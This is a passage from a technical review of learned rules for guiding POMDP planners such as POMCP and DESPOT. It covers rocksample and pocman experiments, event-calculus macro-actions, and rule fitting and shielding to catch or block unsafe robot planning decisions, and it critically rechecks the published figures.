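To test bad advice, Meli and colleagues learned new rocksample rules from 1,000 runs with only 1,024 simulations per decision, the point at which plain POMCP's return drops sharply. (The same change left the pocman rule as it was.) Three of the resulting rules are clearly worse. One makes any unsampled rock within two cells a target, even if it is almost certainly bad. Another tells the rover to sample a target at 70% instead of 90%, which is too early. If nothing else is left to earn, sampling a rock at 70% has an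 expected value of 4, whereas checking it first and then sampling only a good rock is worth 6.65. The third rule is for leaving:

```
exit :- num_sampled(N), N >= 25, guess(R,V), V <= 40.
```

Meli and colleagues describe the exit rule as depending only on the number of rocks sampled, although its text also requires a rock with at most a 40% probability of being good. Their description makes sense because this version omits `not sampled(R)`, so the rock the rover has just sampled can meet that requirement. In standard rocksample, a good rock turns bad when the rover samples it, so if the feature map still reports that rock, its probability is now zero. On a grid with four rocks, the rule then suggests leaving after the first sample.

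They tried these rules in POMCP in two ways. Soft guidance left every rollout action some probability, and the return stayed close to that of plain POMCP for all numbers of rocks and simulations, though the loss was somewhat larger on bigger grids. Hard exclusion set the probability of every rollout action outside the rules to zero, and the return collapsed even on small grids. The tree could still branch on every action in both versions, so excluding actions from the rollouts was enough to ruin the estimates that the tree depends on.

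This is good evidence for soft guidance when rules are bad, but weaker evidence against hard exclusion in general, because the paper doesn't test good rules with hard exclusion. That combination might have done better than soft guidance. The poor rules also leave many situations uncovered. If no rock lies within two cells and the rover has sampled nothing, they suggest no action, so every rollout weight is zero. The paper doesn't describe what the program does then. Some of the collapse may come from these gaps rather than from bad suggestions.

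The poor rules barely affected DESPOT when it used the informed upper bound, but they greatly reduced its performance with the uninformed one. So DESPOT most needs rules when its upper bound is uninformed, which is also when bad rules do the most harm. Rules learned from fewer traces caused similar losses.

On 24 × 24 grids, poor rules raised the return in the 2023 results but lowered it slightly in the 2024 results. The 2023 planner had hand-written rollouts, which could correct for missing knowledge in the tree. Its poor rules also came from traces with more simulations per decision (2,048 for one set and 32,768 for the other, compared with 1,024 in 2024). A user without hand-written advice should expect the 2024 result.

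### Comparison with a recurrent learner

Meli and colleagues also compared the rules with AIS (approximate information state), a reinforcement learning method that trains a recurrent neural network to summarise the agent's history and choose actions. Trained on a 12 × 12 grid with five random seeds, AIS needed about 20,000 runs and 1.5 hours to reach a stable return, while the rules needed 1,000 runs and 0.3 hours. The network can handle different grid sizes but not different numbers of rocks, so they had to train it separately for four and eight rocks, whereas the rules from the four-rock setting worked for both.

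On larger grids, DESPOT with learned rules always earned more than AIS, and POMCP with learned rules usually did. The exception was with four rocks on grids of 18 × 18 or larger, where AIS beat POMCP. The paper does not explain this, but the reason may be that on a large, sparse grid most simulations end in long, largely random rollouts that rarely reach another rock, while a trained network can go straight to one.

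The reported training times do not fit the paper's other figures. Plain POMCP took about 1 second per decision with 32,768 simulations, and a run in the training set-up lasts about 17 steps. At that speed, 1,000 runs take about 4.7 hours, but the paper reports 12 minutes. Mazzi and colleagues' average of 18 seconds per run gives a similar total of 5 hours. Running about 24 problems in parallel would explain the difference, although the paper doesn't mention this. The rules may well have taken more total computing time to obtain than the network.

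Counting runs also understates how much data the training uses. POMCP simulates 32,768 futures for each decision in the training runs, so 1,000 runs of 17 steps require more than 550 million. This matters little if simulation takes negligible compute, but then AIS can easily generate its 20,000 runs too. If every run took place in the real world, needing only 1,000 would be a real advantage, provided that the planner already had an accurate simulator.

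The returns also don't directly compare rules with networks, because POMCP and DESPOT use the simulator before every move and AIS does not. Meli and colleagues give this as one reason for their method's higher returns. It would be more direct to compare the rules with a network that guides the rollouts or the default policy of the same planner.

### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest for rocksample. Learned rules improved POMCP's return there on several grid sizes and with four, eight and twenty rocks, and they let it plan with far fewer simulations in the training set-up. They also improved DESPOT and AdaOPS when the upper bound was uninformed. For pocman and battery, the evidence is limited to one large effect against a very weak baseline and a 20% gain on long paths.

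All three domains are small simulated problems in which the planner has a perfect simulator. The number of runs is modest, at 50 per setting where the papers state it, and the 2024 paper states it only for the tests in the training set-up. Nearly all the 2024 results for good rocksample rules use a single set of rules learned from a single batch of traces. The ± figures therefore reflect luck in the test problems, but not how much the results would change if the rules were learned again from new traces. More runs would make the averages more precise, but they wouldn't measure that variation.

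The researchers also made several choices with the test problems in mind. They tuned the head start by trial and error in the same domains and added the `target` atom, which most of the rocksample rules depend on. Someone applying the method to a new problem would have to make such choices without knowing which ones work.

Finally, all of these results come from one group at Verona. Its 2025 experiments with Veronese concern macro-actions, a different kind of advice. The group has released its code, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons with little effort. The most informative ones would test a pocman agent that only avoids walls, good rules with hard exclusion, and learned and hand-written advice with the same number of seconds per move.

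## Learning rules for actions that continue over time

The learned rules described so far depend only on the present belief. They can't express "keep going east until you reach the rock", which requires knowing what the rover was just doing, or "check a rock at most five times", which requires a count. In 2025, Veronese and colleagues addressed the first limitation by learning rules for when an action should begin and when it should continue. They use these rules to generate macro-actions, each several steps long, and suggest them to the planner. Planners had used macro-actions before, but people usually wrote them by hand for each domain or trained neural networks to produce them.

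### Event calculus

Event calculus is a logic for working out what events change and what stays the same between them. Kowalski and Sergot developed it in the 1980s. Two ASP rules about a light show its main idea:

```
holds(light,T) :- init(light,T).
holds(light,T) :- holds(light,T-1), not end(light,T).
```

Under the first rule, the light is on at time step T if someone switches it on at T, and under the second, it stays on until someone switches it off. If someone switches it on at step 3 and nobody switches it off, it is still on at step 10.

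Veronese and colleagues apply this to actions, such as moving east. They also replace the `not end` condition with `contd`, a condition for continuing. An action with no rule for continuing it therefore stops after one step, whereas in the original version an action with no rule for ending it goes on forever. The new default is safer in a planner, because a missing rule only shortens a suggestion.

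### From two moves east to a macro-action

The training runs are of the same kind as before, but the examples now come only from stretches in which the planner repeated an action. The first step of a stretch provides examples for `init`, and each later step provides examples for `contd`. Suppose rock 2 is two cells east of the rover, which moves east twice to reach it:

| Step | Include | Exclude | Context |
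|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `init(east)` | `init(north)`, `init(west)` and so on | `dist(2,2)`, `delta_x(2,2)` and so on |
| 2 | `contd(east)` | `contd(north)` and so on | `dist(2,1)`, `delta_x(2,1)` and so on |

ILASP learned a pair of rules for each direction. These are the ones for east and north, with the variables renamed:

```
init(east)   :- delta_x(R,X), X > 0, delta_y(R,Y), Y < 1,
                guess(R,V), V > 70.
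contd(east)  :- delta_x(R,X), X > 0, delta_y(R,Y), Y < 1,
                guess(R,V), V > 70.
init(north)  :- delta_y(R,Y), Y > 0, dist(R,D), D > 1,
                guess(R,V), V > 60.
contd(north) :- delta_y(R,Y), Y > 0, dist(R,D), D < 3,
                guess(R,V), V > 50.
```

To turn such rules into a sequence, the solver also needs the part of the transition model that describes how moves change distances. If rock 2 is good with a probability of 80%, `init(east)` applies at step 1. The move reduces `delta_x` from 2 to 1, so `contd(east)` applies at step 2. The second move reduces it to 0, the condition fails, and the macro-action is east, east. (The transition rule in the paper has the sign reversed, so moving east would take the rover further from a rock in the east and the macro-action would never end.)

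These rules use only atoms that come from the transition model, so they don't need the hand-supplied `target` atom that all the earlier movement rules depended on. The planner seldom repeated a check or a sample, so Veronese and colleagues learned macro-actions only for the four moves. They took the checking and sampling rules from Meli and colleagues and removed `target`. As a side effect, the first checking rule now suggests checking every rock at the start of a run, when every rock is at 50%. The old rules suggested nothing at that point.

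### How much the rules say about time

For east, west and south, the conditions for starting a macro-action are the same as those for continuing it. So applying an ordinary rule repeatedly, with the transition model updating the distances, would produce the same macro-actions in these directions.

Only the rules for north differ, and they behave oddly. Suppose the only promising rock is five cells due north. The rules start a move north, which leaves the rock four cells away. Because `contd(north)` requires fewer than three, the macro-action ends after one step. The same happens at four cells. At three cells, the rules produce a macro-action of three moves. If the rock is one cell away, `init(north)` doesn't apply and the rules produce no move towards it. The lower probability required to continue (50% instead of 60%) has no effect here, because moving doesn't change the belief about a rock.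 It could matter only if a second rock met the condition for continuing, which the rules allow because R can stand for a different rock at each step.

The rule for west requires a rock to the west and less than two cells away, which means exactly one cell west. A macro-action to the west therefore lasts one move unless another rock lies directly beyond the first. The rule's reported coverage is still 99%, the highest of the four. The rover has to leave by the right-hand edge and probably seldom repeats a move west, so west is an excluded action in most examples, and a rule that almost never applies is correct in those.

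One cause may be the choice of examples. When the rover reaches a rock and stops to sample it, that step isn't part of a stretch of repeated moves, so it provides no example. ILASP therefore gets no evidence that the rover should stop going east there. It can learn when not to go east only from steps where the planner was repeating some other action.

Veronese and colleagues point out that their coverage figures, from 83% to 99%, are far higher than the 57% to 73% for the earlier movement rules. But the two sets come from different examples, because the new examples leave out every move that the planner made only once.

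### Macro-actions in the two planners

At the start of a run, the program computes one macro-action for each action whose rules apply. At each real step, POMCP favours the corresponding action in every macro-action. The program computes new macro-actions only when the longest has run out. A rover crossing eight cells needs one evaluation of the rules instead of eight. This could save a lot of time, because evaluating rules during the search made each simulation three to six times slower in the 2024 experiments.

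The saving comes from reusing old advice. Suppose the macro-action is five moves east towards a rock with an 80% chance of being valuable. After two moves, the planner checks the rock and gets a bad reading. The remaining suggestions still favour east, although the rules would no longer produce them. The program also counts the check as the third move, so the sequence no longer lines up with the moves actually made. Because the guidance is soft, POMCP can still reject the suggestion when it searches from the updated belief. The problem should be worse in Pocman, where a ghost can appear in the corridor at any step.

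As before, rules affect POMCP through the rollout weights and a head start in UCT. Veronese and colleagues describe the head start only as setting the count $N(ha)$ to 10, and argue that this raises the action's UCT value. In the standard formula, it lowers the value. With $c = 10$ and 100 simulations at the root, the bonus is 21.5 for a count of 1 and 6.8 for a count of 10. Their argument does follow from the formula they print, which has $\log N(ha)/N(h)$ under the square root instead of $\log N(h)/N(ha)$, but that formula would keep favouring the actions already tried most, so it must be a misprint. In the 2024 planner, Meli and colleagues also start the average $V(ha)$ at $c$, which gives the suggested action a total of 16.8. The new planner extends that one and most likely does the same.

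In DESPOT, the longest macro-action supplies the default action for the lower bound. Choosing by length means fewer evaluations of the rules, but length is a poor guide to value. If one rock is eight cells east with a 75% probability of being valuable and another is one cell south with a 95% probability, the eight-move sequence is chosen, even though the southern rock is closer and has an expected reward of 9 instead of 5.

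The published algorithm also has no step for a belief to which no rule applies. Every macro-action is then empty, and the algorithm as printed would keep recomputing them without ever acting. The actual implementation presumably falls back on ordinary planning.

### Results in rocksample

After training the macro-actions with four rocks, Veronese and colleagues tested them with eight rocks on progressively larger grids. In POMCP, the macro-actions produced much higher returns than planning without rules, about the same returns as the time-independent rules, and nearly the same as hand-written advice. They also took less time per step. In DESPOT with an uninformed upper bound, all three kinds of advice produced similar returns, which were lower than those of hand-written advice with the informed bound. The macro-actions were always faster there than the hand-written advice, but their speed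 was not clearly different from that of the time-independent rules.

So in rocksample the only gain is in speed, and only in POMCP. This is consistent with the learned rules, since time-independent rules could express most of them.

Much as before, the macro-actions nearly always earned more than AIS, the recurrent network from the 2024 tests. They also reportedly took far less time to prepare, although the earlier doubts about the training times apply here too.

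### Results in pocman

For pocman, ILASP learned to favour directions in which the probability of a ghost is below 80% and the probability of food is above 40%. The 2024 rule ignored food and set the limit for ghosts at 50%. The macro-actions again made POMCP faster, especially in large mazes, but no kind of advice improved its return much. The results for DESPOT are more informative:

| Default policy | Upper bound | 10 × 10, standard | 17 × 19, standard | 10 × 10, harder | 17 × 19, harder |
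|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-actions | Informed | 59.02 | 71.51 | 21.21 | 12.87 |
| Time-independent rule | Informed | 55.64 | 67.08 | 6.71 | 10.63 |
| Always north | Informed | 35.56 | 21.78 | 9.29 | −1.37 |
| Macro-actions | Uninformed | 63.26 | 65.39 | 7.57 | 9.78 |
| Time-independent rule | Uninformed | 53.42 | 64.10 | 9.40 | 11.07 |
| Always north | Uninformed | 2.67 | −1.37 | 0.63 | −4.84 |

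The third row combines a fixed action with the informed upper bound, which the 2024 experiments never did. In the standard setting, this bound greatly helps the fixed action in the small maze, but the fixed action still scores 20 to 23 points less than the two kinds of learned rule there, and 45 to 50 points less in the large maze. In the harder setting, it scores only 12 to 14 points less than they do in the large maze. In the small maze there, it scores slightly higher than the time-independent rule but well below the macro-actions. Rules can therefore be useful in pocman even when the upper bound is good.

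The macro-actions beat the time-independent rule in six of the eight comparisons. The largest gain by far is in the harder version of the small maze, where the macro-actions score 21.21 and the time-independent rule scores 6.71. But in 2024 Meli and colleagues reported 17.56 for the time-independent rule with the same bound and maze. Four of the eight figures for that rule are lower in the 2025 table than in the 2024 one, while the other four and all the figures for hand-written advice are identical to the second decimal. Veronese and colleagues don't explain the changes. With the 2024 figure, the gain in the harder small maze shrinks from 14.5 points to 3.65, which is less than the stated uncertainty of the macro-actions' score (±4.70). The only large gain left is in the standard small maze, where the macro-actions score 63.26 against 53.42.

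That gain may have little to do with time. The new rule has a condition on food and the old one doesn't, so they differ both in their conditions and in how long their suggestions last. A time-independent rule with the same conditions on food and ghosts would separate the two effects, but the experiments don't include one.

The evidence that macro-actions generalise better is also weak. In the larger maze, they scored below hand-written advice in all four comparisons, as did the time-independent rule. In DESPOT, they took between 5 and 36 milliseconds longer per step than the time-independent rule in every comparison, out of a total of about 1.1 seconds.

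### Mixed sequences and counts

The method learns only repetitions of one action. A useful routine in rocksample might be "check the rock, move next to it, check again and sample it", but it contains no stretch of repeated actions, so it gives the method no examples to learn from. The planner can still carry out the routine, but only by following several suggestions in turn.

Rules that use `contd` also can't express counts, such as the limit on checks in the hand-written rocksample advice, because `contd` doesn't capture how long an action has lasted. Veronese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't express the pocman advice to avoid changing direction. The simplest remedy for counts may be a feature such as `num_checks(R,N)`, which would let an ordinary rule include the limit without temporal logic, just as `num_sampled` already counts samples. But the person who chooses the features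 would have to think of it first, and every extra atom enlarges the search space.

Veronese and colleagues proposed linear temporal logic as the next step. In *Learning Symbolic Temporal Advice for Guiding Reinforcement Learning (Extended Abstract)* (2026), Skaisgiris, Veronese and Meli applied it to a different kind of agent, a Q-learning agent, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. They used ILASP to learn formulas with operators such as "eventually" and "until", which high-return runs had to satisfy and low-return runs had to violate. They then converted each formula into an automaton and made the agent more likely to choose actions that bring the automaton closer to acceptance.

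On rocksample grids of three sizes, this advice beat unguided learning. Time-independent rules and persistent macro-actions did worse than no advice, which surprised the researchers. The difference may arise because a planner can search from its current belief and reject a poor suggestion at once, whereas a Q-learning agent has to discover the mistake through experience. Nobody has yet reported a test of the new formulas in POMCP or DESPOT.

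The formulas also express less about order and duration than they appear to. Skaisgiris and colleagues used a hand-written policy that never checks a rock from a distance, and the formula for checking forbids distant checks. The formula for moving down is "if a rock at a distance will eventually be checked, then always move down". Any run without distant checks satisfies it, wherever the rover goes. The same is true of most of the formulas for the other actions, and Skaisgiris and colleagues acknowledge that several formulas encode the same behaviour in different forms. The learner had operators that can express order and duration, but it could fit the demonstrations largely without expressing either.

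Other work on learning temporal structure starts from different information. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses ILASP to learn reward machines, which are automata that track an agent's progress through a task and give rewards based on it. Each example carries a penalty for leaving it uncovered, so the learner can leave a few noisy examples uncovered. Such an automaton can count to five by using a separate state for each number, but it describes what the task rewards, not which action to try next. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a teacher labels runs and answers questions in plain language while the program learns a temporal formula. That could help with formulas like the one for moving down, because a person who saw a run with one distant check followed only by downward moves would immediately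 label it as bad.

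## Checking and restricting decisions with rules

A wrong action can make a robot collide with something, which is more serious than the simulations a planner wastes on a wrong suggestion. When actions are dangerous, a person may want to find the planner's bad decisions afterwards or prevent them. Before their work on soft guidance, three of the Verona researchers developed a method that does both. An expert writes the form of a rule and leaves its numbers blank, and a solver fills them in from the planner's recorded decisions. The finished rule can flag decisions that violate it, or act as a shield that keeps the planner from considering actions that would. Unlike ILASP, which learns a rule's conditions as well as its numbers, this method relies on the expert to choose the conditions.

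### Filling in a rule template

*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) explains its method with a robot that travels along a fixed path of eight segments. Each segment is clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed, and the robot has only noisy readings of how obstructed each one is. For each stretch of a segment, the robot chooses a slow, medium or fast speed, and its reward is the stretch's length multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 respectively. Higher speeds make collisions more likely, and each collision subtracts 100 from the reward.

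Suppose the expert writes the template "go fast if and only if the belief that the segment is clear is at least $x$", and requires $x$ to be at least 90%. The planner's records contain five decisions:

| Decision | Belief that the segment is clear | Speed | What the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | Fast | $x \le 97\%$ |
| 2 | 93% | Fast | $x \le 93\%$ |
| 3 | 88% | Medium | $x > 88\%$ |
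| 4 | 70% | Slow | $x > 70\%$ |
| 5 | 35% | Fast | $x \le 35\%$ |

No permitted threshold fits decision 5. An ordinary solver would find no solution, so the method uses MAX-SMT, which handles logical formulas containing arithmetic and separates hard conditions from soft ones. The expert's 90% requirement is hard. For each decision $t$, the method adds a soft condition $l_t \lor r_t$, where $r_t$ means that the rule fits the decision and $l_t$ is a dummy variable that exempts the decision from the rule. The solver looks for the threshold that needs the fewest exemptions. Any value from 90% to 93% needs only one, for decision 5. A second pass then moves the threshold as close as possible to the recorded beliefs, which here gives 93%.

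The real template for the robot also lets it go fast if the segment is very unlikely to be heavily obstructed, or if the probabilities of "clear" and "lightly obstructed" both exceed lower thresholds. On 100 recorded runs, the solver took 70 seconds and produced a rule that fails on 33 of 3,500 decisions.

### Ranking the exceptions

Some of those 33 decisions narrowly miss a threshold, and others are nowhere near it. To separate them, the program generates random beliefs that satisfy the rule and finds the one nearest to the belief behind each exception. It measures the gap by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no state in common:

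$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

In the small example, the nearest acceptable belief is 93% clear. Decision 5, at 35%, is about 0.47 from that belief, while a fast move at 91% would be only 0.03 away. For the robot, the researchers call a decision unexpected if its distance is at least 0.1.

The next table shows six of the 33 exceptions, all of them fast moves. The last column is calculated from the collision rates for fast moves in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2023), which are 2.8% in a clear segment, 11% in a lightly obstructed one and 25% in a heavily obstructed one.

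| Clear | Lightly obstructed | Heavily obstructed | Distance | Unexpected? | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.5% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 0.353 | Yes | 12.9% |
| 26.1% | 46.1% | 27.8% | 0.309 | Yes | 12.8% |
| 67.1% | 19.8% | 13.1% | 0.172 | Yes | 7.3% |
| 67.8% | 22.8% | 9.4% | 0.139 | Yes | 6.8% |
| 77.5% | 19.6% | 2.9% | 0.041 | No | 5.1% |
| 82.6% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 0.011 | No | 4.4% |

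Distance from the rule corresponds well to risk here. In the first two decisions, the robot went fast while knowing almost nothing about the segment. But whether a decision counts as unexpected also depends on which runs the solver was given. When Mazzi and colleagues fitted the same template to ten runs instead of 100, the thresholds were looser, and the fourth decision in the table was only 0.03 from the rule and no longer counted as unexpected.

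### How well the method finds errors

The researchers measured accuracy on tiger, the two-door problem from Saad's example, because its exact solution shows which decisions are wrong. The reward is −1 for listening, 10 for finding the treasure and −100 for finding the tiger. The template has one threshold for listening and one for opening a door, with the second above 90%. The researchers induced errors by lowering UCT's exploration constant $c$ from its correct value of 110, which makes the planner sometimes settle on an action too early.

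For one faulty planner with $c = 40$, the fitted rule was to listen up to a belief of 84.7% and open a door from 96.6%. The rule has a gap because one reading brings the belief to 85%, a second that agrees brings it to 97%, and no sequence of readings produces a belief in between. The rule therefore amounts to listening until one door leads by two readings.

The comparison was with isolation forest, a standard program for finding rare data points, which had no template to work from:

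| $c$ | Wrong decisions | AUC, fitted rule | AUC, isolation forest | F1, fitted rule | F1, isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.04% | 0.993 | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.020 |
| 65 | 2.03% | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 0.771 |
| 40 | 23.74% | 0.995 | 0.675 | 0.980 | 0.437 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong decision ranks above a randomly chosen right one. F1 combines the share of flagged decisions that are wrong with the share of wrong decisions that the method flags. The fitted rule's accuracy was at least 98.7%, but accuracy means little with $c = 85$, where a program that flags nothing would be 99.96% accurate. The F1 figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the distance threshold that gave the best F1 on the test data. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The fitted rule was slower, taking about 13 to 15 seconds for 1,000 runs compared with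 less than one second, but the planner needed 158 seconds to produce those runs.

These results show the value of the expert's knowledge more than the value of the fitting. The possible beliefs in the tiger problem are about 50%, 85%, 97% and so on, so the expert's 90% requirement already identifies every premature opening, whatever threshold the solver finds. In the robot problem, where the thresholds are harder to guess, there is no exact solution to compare with. The researchers inspected the flagged decisions by hand. This can reveal false alarms but not how many errors the rule missed.

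### From a fitted rule to a shield

*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021) uses the same rules to block decisions in advance. Before each search, the program lists the legal actions. An action is legal if no rule covers it, if the current belief satisfies its rule, or if the belief is within 0.1 of one of 1,000 sample beliefs that satisfy it. If no action is legal, the agent takes a safe default action, such as listening in the Tiger problem. POMCP then searches as usual, except that the first action of every simulation must be legal.

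The shield applies only to that first action because POMCP has no updated belief to test further down the tree. Later moves in a simulation can therefore be dangerous, and the simulation's return affects the value of the legal actions.

The researchers fitted a shield to the decisions of each faulty planner and then ran the same planner with it, over 1,000 runs of tiger and 100 of the robot problem:

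| Problem | $c$ | Return without shield | Return with shield | Decisions changed | Seconds without shield | Seconds with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 110 (correct) | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| Tiger | 80 | 3.59 | 3.70 | 4 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| Tiger | 60 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 121 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Tiger | 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 647 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| Robot | 103 (correct) | 24.72 | 26.05 | 7 | 10.17 | 10.12 |
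| Robot | 90 | 18.03 | 22.68 | 12 | 10.17 | 10.17 |
| Robot | 70 | 4.94 | 8.97 | 51 | 10.28 | 10.38 |
| Robot | 50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 171 | 10.37 | 10.44 |

In tiger, the shield restores the full return every time, because its rules cover all three actions and together describe the whole correct policy. The shielded planner takes longer with $c = 40$ because the unshielded planner opened doors without listening and so finished sooner.

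The robot's shield covers only fast moves. With $c = 50$ it recovers about 1 of the 24 points lost to the bad setting, and this gain is not statistically significant. The planner also makes many mistakes at the other two speeds, such as moving slowly along a clear path. The gain with $c = 90$ is significant but looks too large to come from the blocked moves alone. Even if all twelve had been through heavily obstructed segments, blocking them would have prevented about three collisions, worth 3 points per run. The return rose by 4.65, so luck or changes in later decisions must account for the rest.

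The 2023 version adds an explicit limit on risk. The expert can require, for example, that the thresholds for fast moves keep the probability of a collision below 5%. The solver has to respect this limit, however often the recorded planner exceeded it. Mazzi and colleagues also tested shields on two more problems. In a version of rocksample with eleven rocks, a shield that blocked sampling below a fitted threshold of about 80% raised the return from 8.83 to 10.25 with 2,048 simulations. The shielded planner matched the return of the unshielded planner with 4,096 simulations and took about 60% of the time. In a battery problem with a badly set $c$, a shield raised the return from 30.29 to 42.52.

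The 5% limit is weaker than it sounds. The solver checks the risk at one belief, where both thresholds are just met, but the fitted rule allows a fast move if the segment is either at least 91% likely to be clear or at most 1.1% likely to be heavily obstructed. A segment that is almost certainly lightly obstructed meets the second condition, and the collision risk there is 11%. The tolerance for near misses loosens the limit further. The limit also applies to each move separately. A run has 35 moves, and if each carried a 5% risk, the chance of at least one collision would be 83%.

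### Shields with a formal guarantee

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, compute a shield from the model of the problem instead of from past decisions. The designer lists goal states and unsafe states. The agent must reach a goal state with probability one, and its probability of reaching an unsafe state must be zero. Whether the agent can meet both requirements from a given belief depends only on which states are possible, not on how likely they are. Before the agent starts, a solver computes a winning region, a collection of sets of possible states from which some policy meets both requirements. The shield allows an action only if every set of possible states that could result from it is in the winning region.

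In one example, a robot on a slippery grid moves one cell with probability 0.8 and two cells with probability 0.2. It could be in column 2 or column 3, and there is an obstacle in column 5. Moving east could take it to column 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks the move even if the robot's belief puts almost all the probability on column 2.

Sheng and her co-authors tried two versions of this check. The first prunes actions at the root before the search, as the Verona shield does. The second also checks every simulated step, which is possible because the check needs only a set of particles, not their probabilities. To handle large problems, they split the model into parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a region for each part.

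Plain POMCP entered unsafe states in all nine test problems, and none of the shielded planners did in any problem where the solver finished. The solver exceeded its one-hour limit in three problems when given the whole model, but finished all nine when the model was split, including a variant of rocksample with 1.2 million states. Planners that checked simulated steps as well as the root usually had higher returns than those that checked only the root. In one refuelling problem, the average return was 742 with no shield, −262 with pruning only at the root and 905 with checks throughout. The negative return suggests that the robot stayed safe but rarely reached its goal. A root check keeps a safe route open, but the planner still values actions using simulations that take unsafe shortcuts. In the largest rocksample problem, shielding reduced the return from 1,008 to 540 even with checks throughout.

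Each average comes from only ten runs, which would be weak evidence of safety without the proof. The proof assumes that the model is correct and the particles include every possible state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that a sampled belief can miss an unsafe state. They used 10,000 particles, and a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be absent from about 37% of samples of that size.

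Some problems also don't allow a guarantee of zero risk. In tiger, the agent can never be certain that a door is safe, however many readings it takes, so this kind of shield would never let it open one. In the robot problem, the shield would allow only the slowest speed. The fitted rules are for cases like these, where the agent has to accept some risk and somebody has to decide how much.

Other researchers have extended computed shields. *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) uses a shield to stop POMCP from exhausting a resource such as a battery. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) recomputes the shield at every step from predictions of where other agents will move. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) applies shields to agents that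 learn by trial and error, to keep the agents safe during training as well.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address small but nonzero risk for a robot whose camera software makes mistakes at a rate its designers can only estimate. They replace the single error rate with a range, track every belief consistent with that range, and allow an action only if it is probably safe under all of them. Suppose the software is right between 75% and 85% of the time, and it reports "clear" for a segment that had a 50% chance of being clear. That chance is now between 75% and 85%. If fast moves require at least 80%, the shield blocks them because the chance could be as low as 75%, even though the middle of the range would pass. The safety guarantee holds with high probability over a limited number of steps. The version that provides it is too slow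 for their largest models, and a faster version based on sampling doesn't have the guarantee.

Some of the difficulty is unavoidable. A classical shield can guarantee safety while allowing as many actions as possible, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can fully keep both guarantees once it tolerates some probability of harm, even when the agent sees the whole state. Over the robot's 35 moves, for example, whether a 5% risk is acceptable now depends on how many more risks the robot will take later, which can't be determined by checking a single move.

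### Unusual decisions and unsafe ones

A formal shield blocks an action because of where it could lead, while a fitted rule blocks it because the planner rarely acts that way. The main objection to fitted rules is that an unusual decision may be right. The robot's rule depends only on the current segment's obstructions, not on the length of each stretch. A fast move earns more on a long stretch, but collision rates don't vary with length. Going fast could therefore be reasonable at 85% on a long stretch and a mistake at 92% on a short one.

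Distance from the rule doesn't measure harm either. In tiger, opening a door at 85% confidence and listening once more at 97% are about equally far from the fitted rule, but the first has an expected reward of −6.5, while the second loses 1 point and causes a short delay. In the battery problem, 122 of the 322 decisions flagged with the worst setting were repeated recharges at the same station, which waste reward but aren't dangerous. This matters little when a person reads a list of exceptions, but a shield blocks every action that is far enough from the rule, harmful or not. Wrongly excluding actions can greatly reduce performance, as happened with the hard exclusions in POMCP's rollouts.

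The opposite problem is that a rule fitted to a flawed planner can preserve its flaws. In the example with five decisions, suppose the planner made two more fast moves at 35% and the expert had set no minimum. A threshold of 93% would now need three excuses and a threshold of 35% only two, so the solver would choose 35%, and the shield would permit the very mistake it should prevent. The robot experiments show a milder version. As $c$ fell from 103 to 50, the number of failed runs rose from 0 to 31 out of 100, and the fitted rule became more permissive:

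| $c$ | Minimum belief in "clear" | Maximum belief in "heavily obstructed" | Failed runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 91.1% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 90 | 91.0% | 1.1% | 1 |
| 70 | 89.8% | 2.7% | 9 |
| 50 | 82.8% | 7.0% | 31 |

In rocksample, the fitted threshold for sampling a rock fell from 83.5% with the most simulations to about 80% with fewer. It stopped there only because the expert had set 80% as the minimum. The battery threshold stayed near 99% throughout, so bad data doesn't always weaken a rule. When it does, the expert's hard requirement provides most of the protection against further weakening.

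The researchers reply that the expert stays in charge. The expert writes the template, sets the hard limits and can read the fitted thresholds and the worst exceptions before the rule blocks anything. A mistake in the template should also become obvious. If an expert accidentally wrote that the robot should go fast only in heavily obstructed segments, the list of exceptions would be long, and the worst would be a fast move at 99% clear. This is an advantage over a shield hidden in a neural network. But neither the 2021 nor the 2023 experiments tested whether people other than the researchers catch such mistakes.

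Reviewers also need to calculate the expected reward of the actions a rule permits, because its thresholds can sound cautious even when the rule or the published figures are wrong. Mazzi and colleagues describe a version of rocksample in which sampling a good rock earns 10 points and sampling a bad one loses 100. Sampling a rock that has an 80% chance of being good therefore loses 12 points on average, and the break-even point is 91%. The robot's rule has a similar problem. On the longest stretch, moving fast through a clear segment earns 4.2 but has a 2.8% chance of losing 100, for an average of 1.4. Moving slowly also earns 1.4, without the risk, and is better than moving fast on every shorter stretch. Either the published figures contain misprints, or both rules allow decisions that lose reward. The second explanation is less likely for the robot, since no run failed with the correct $c$.

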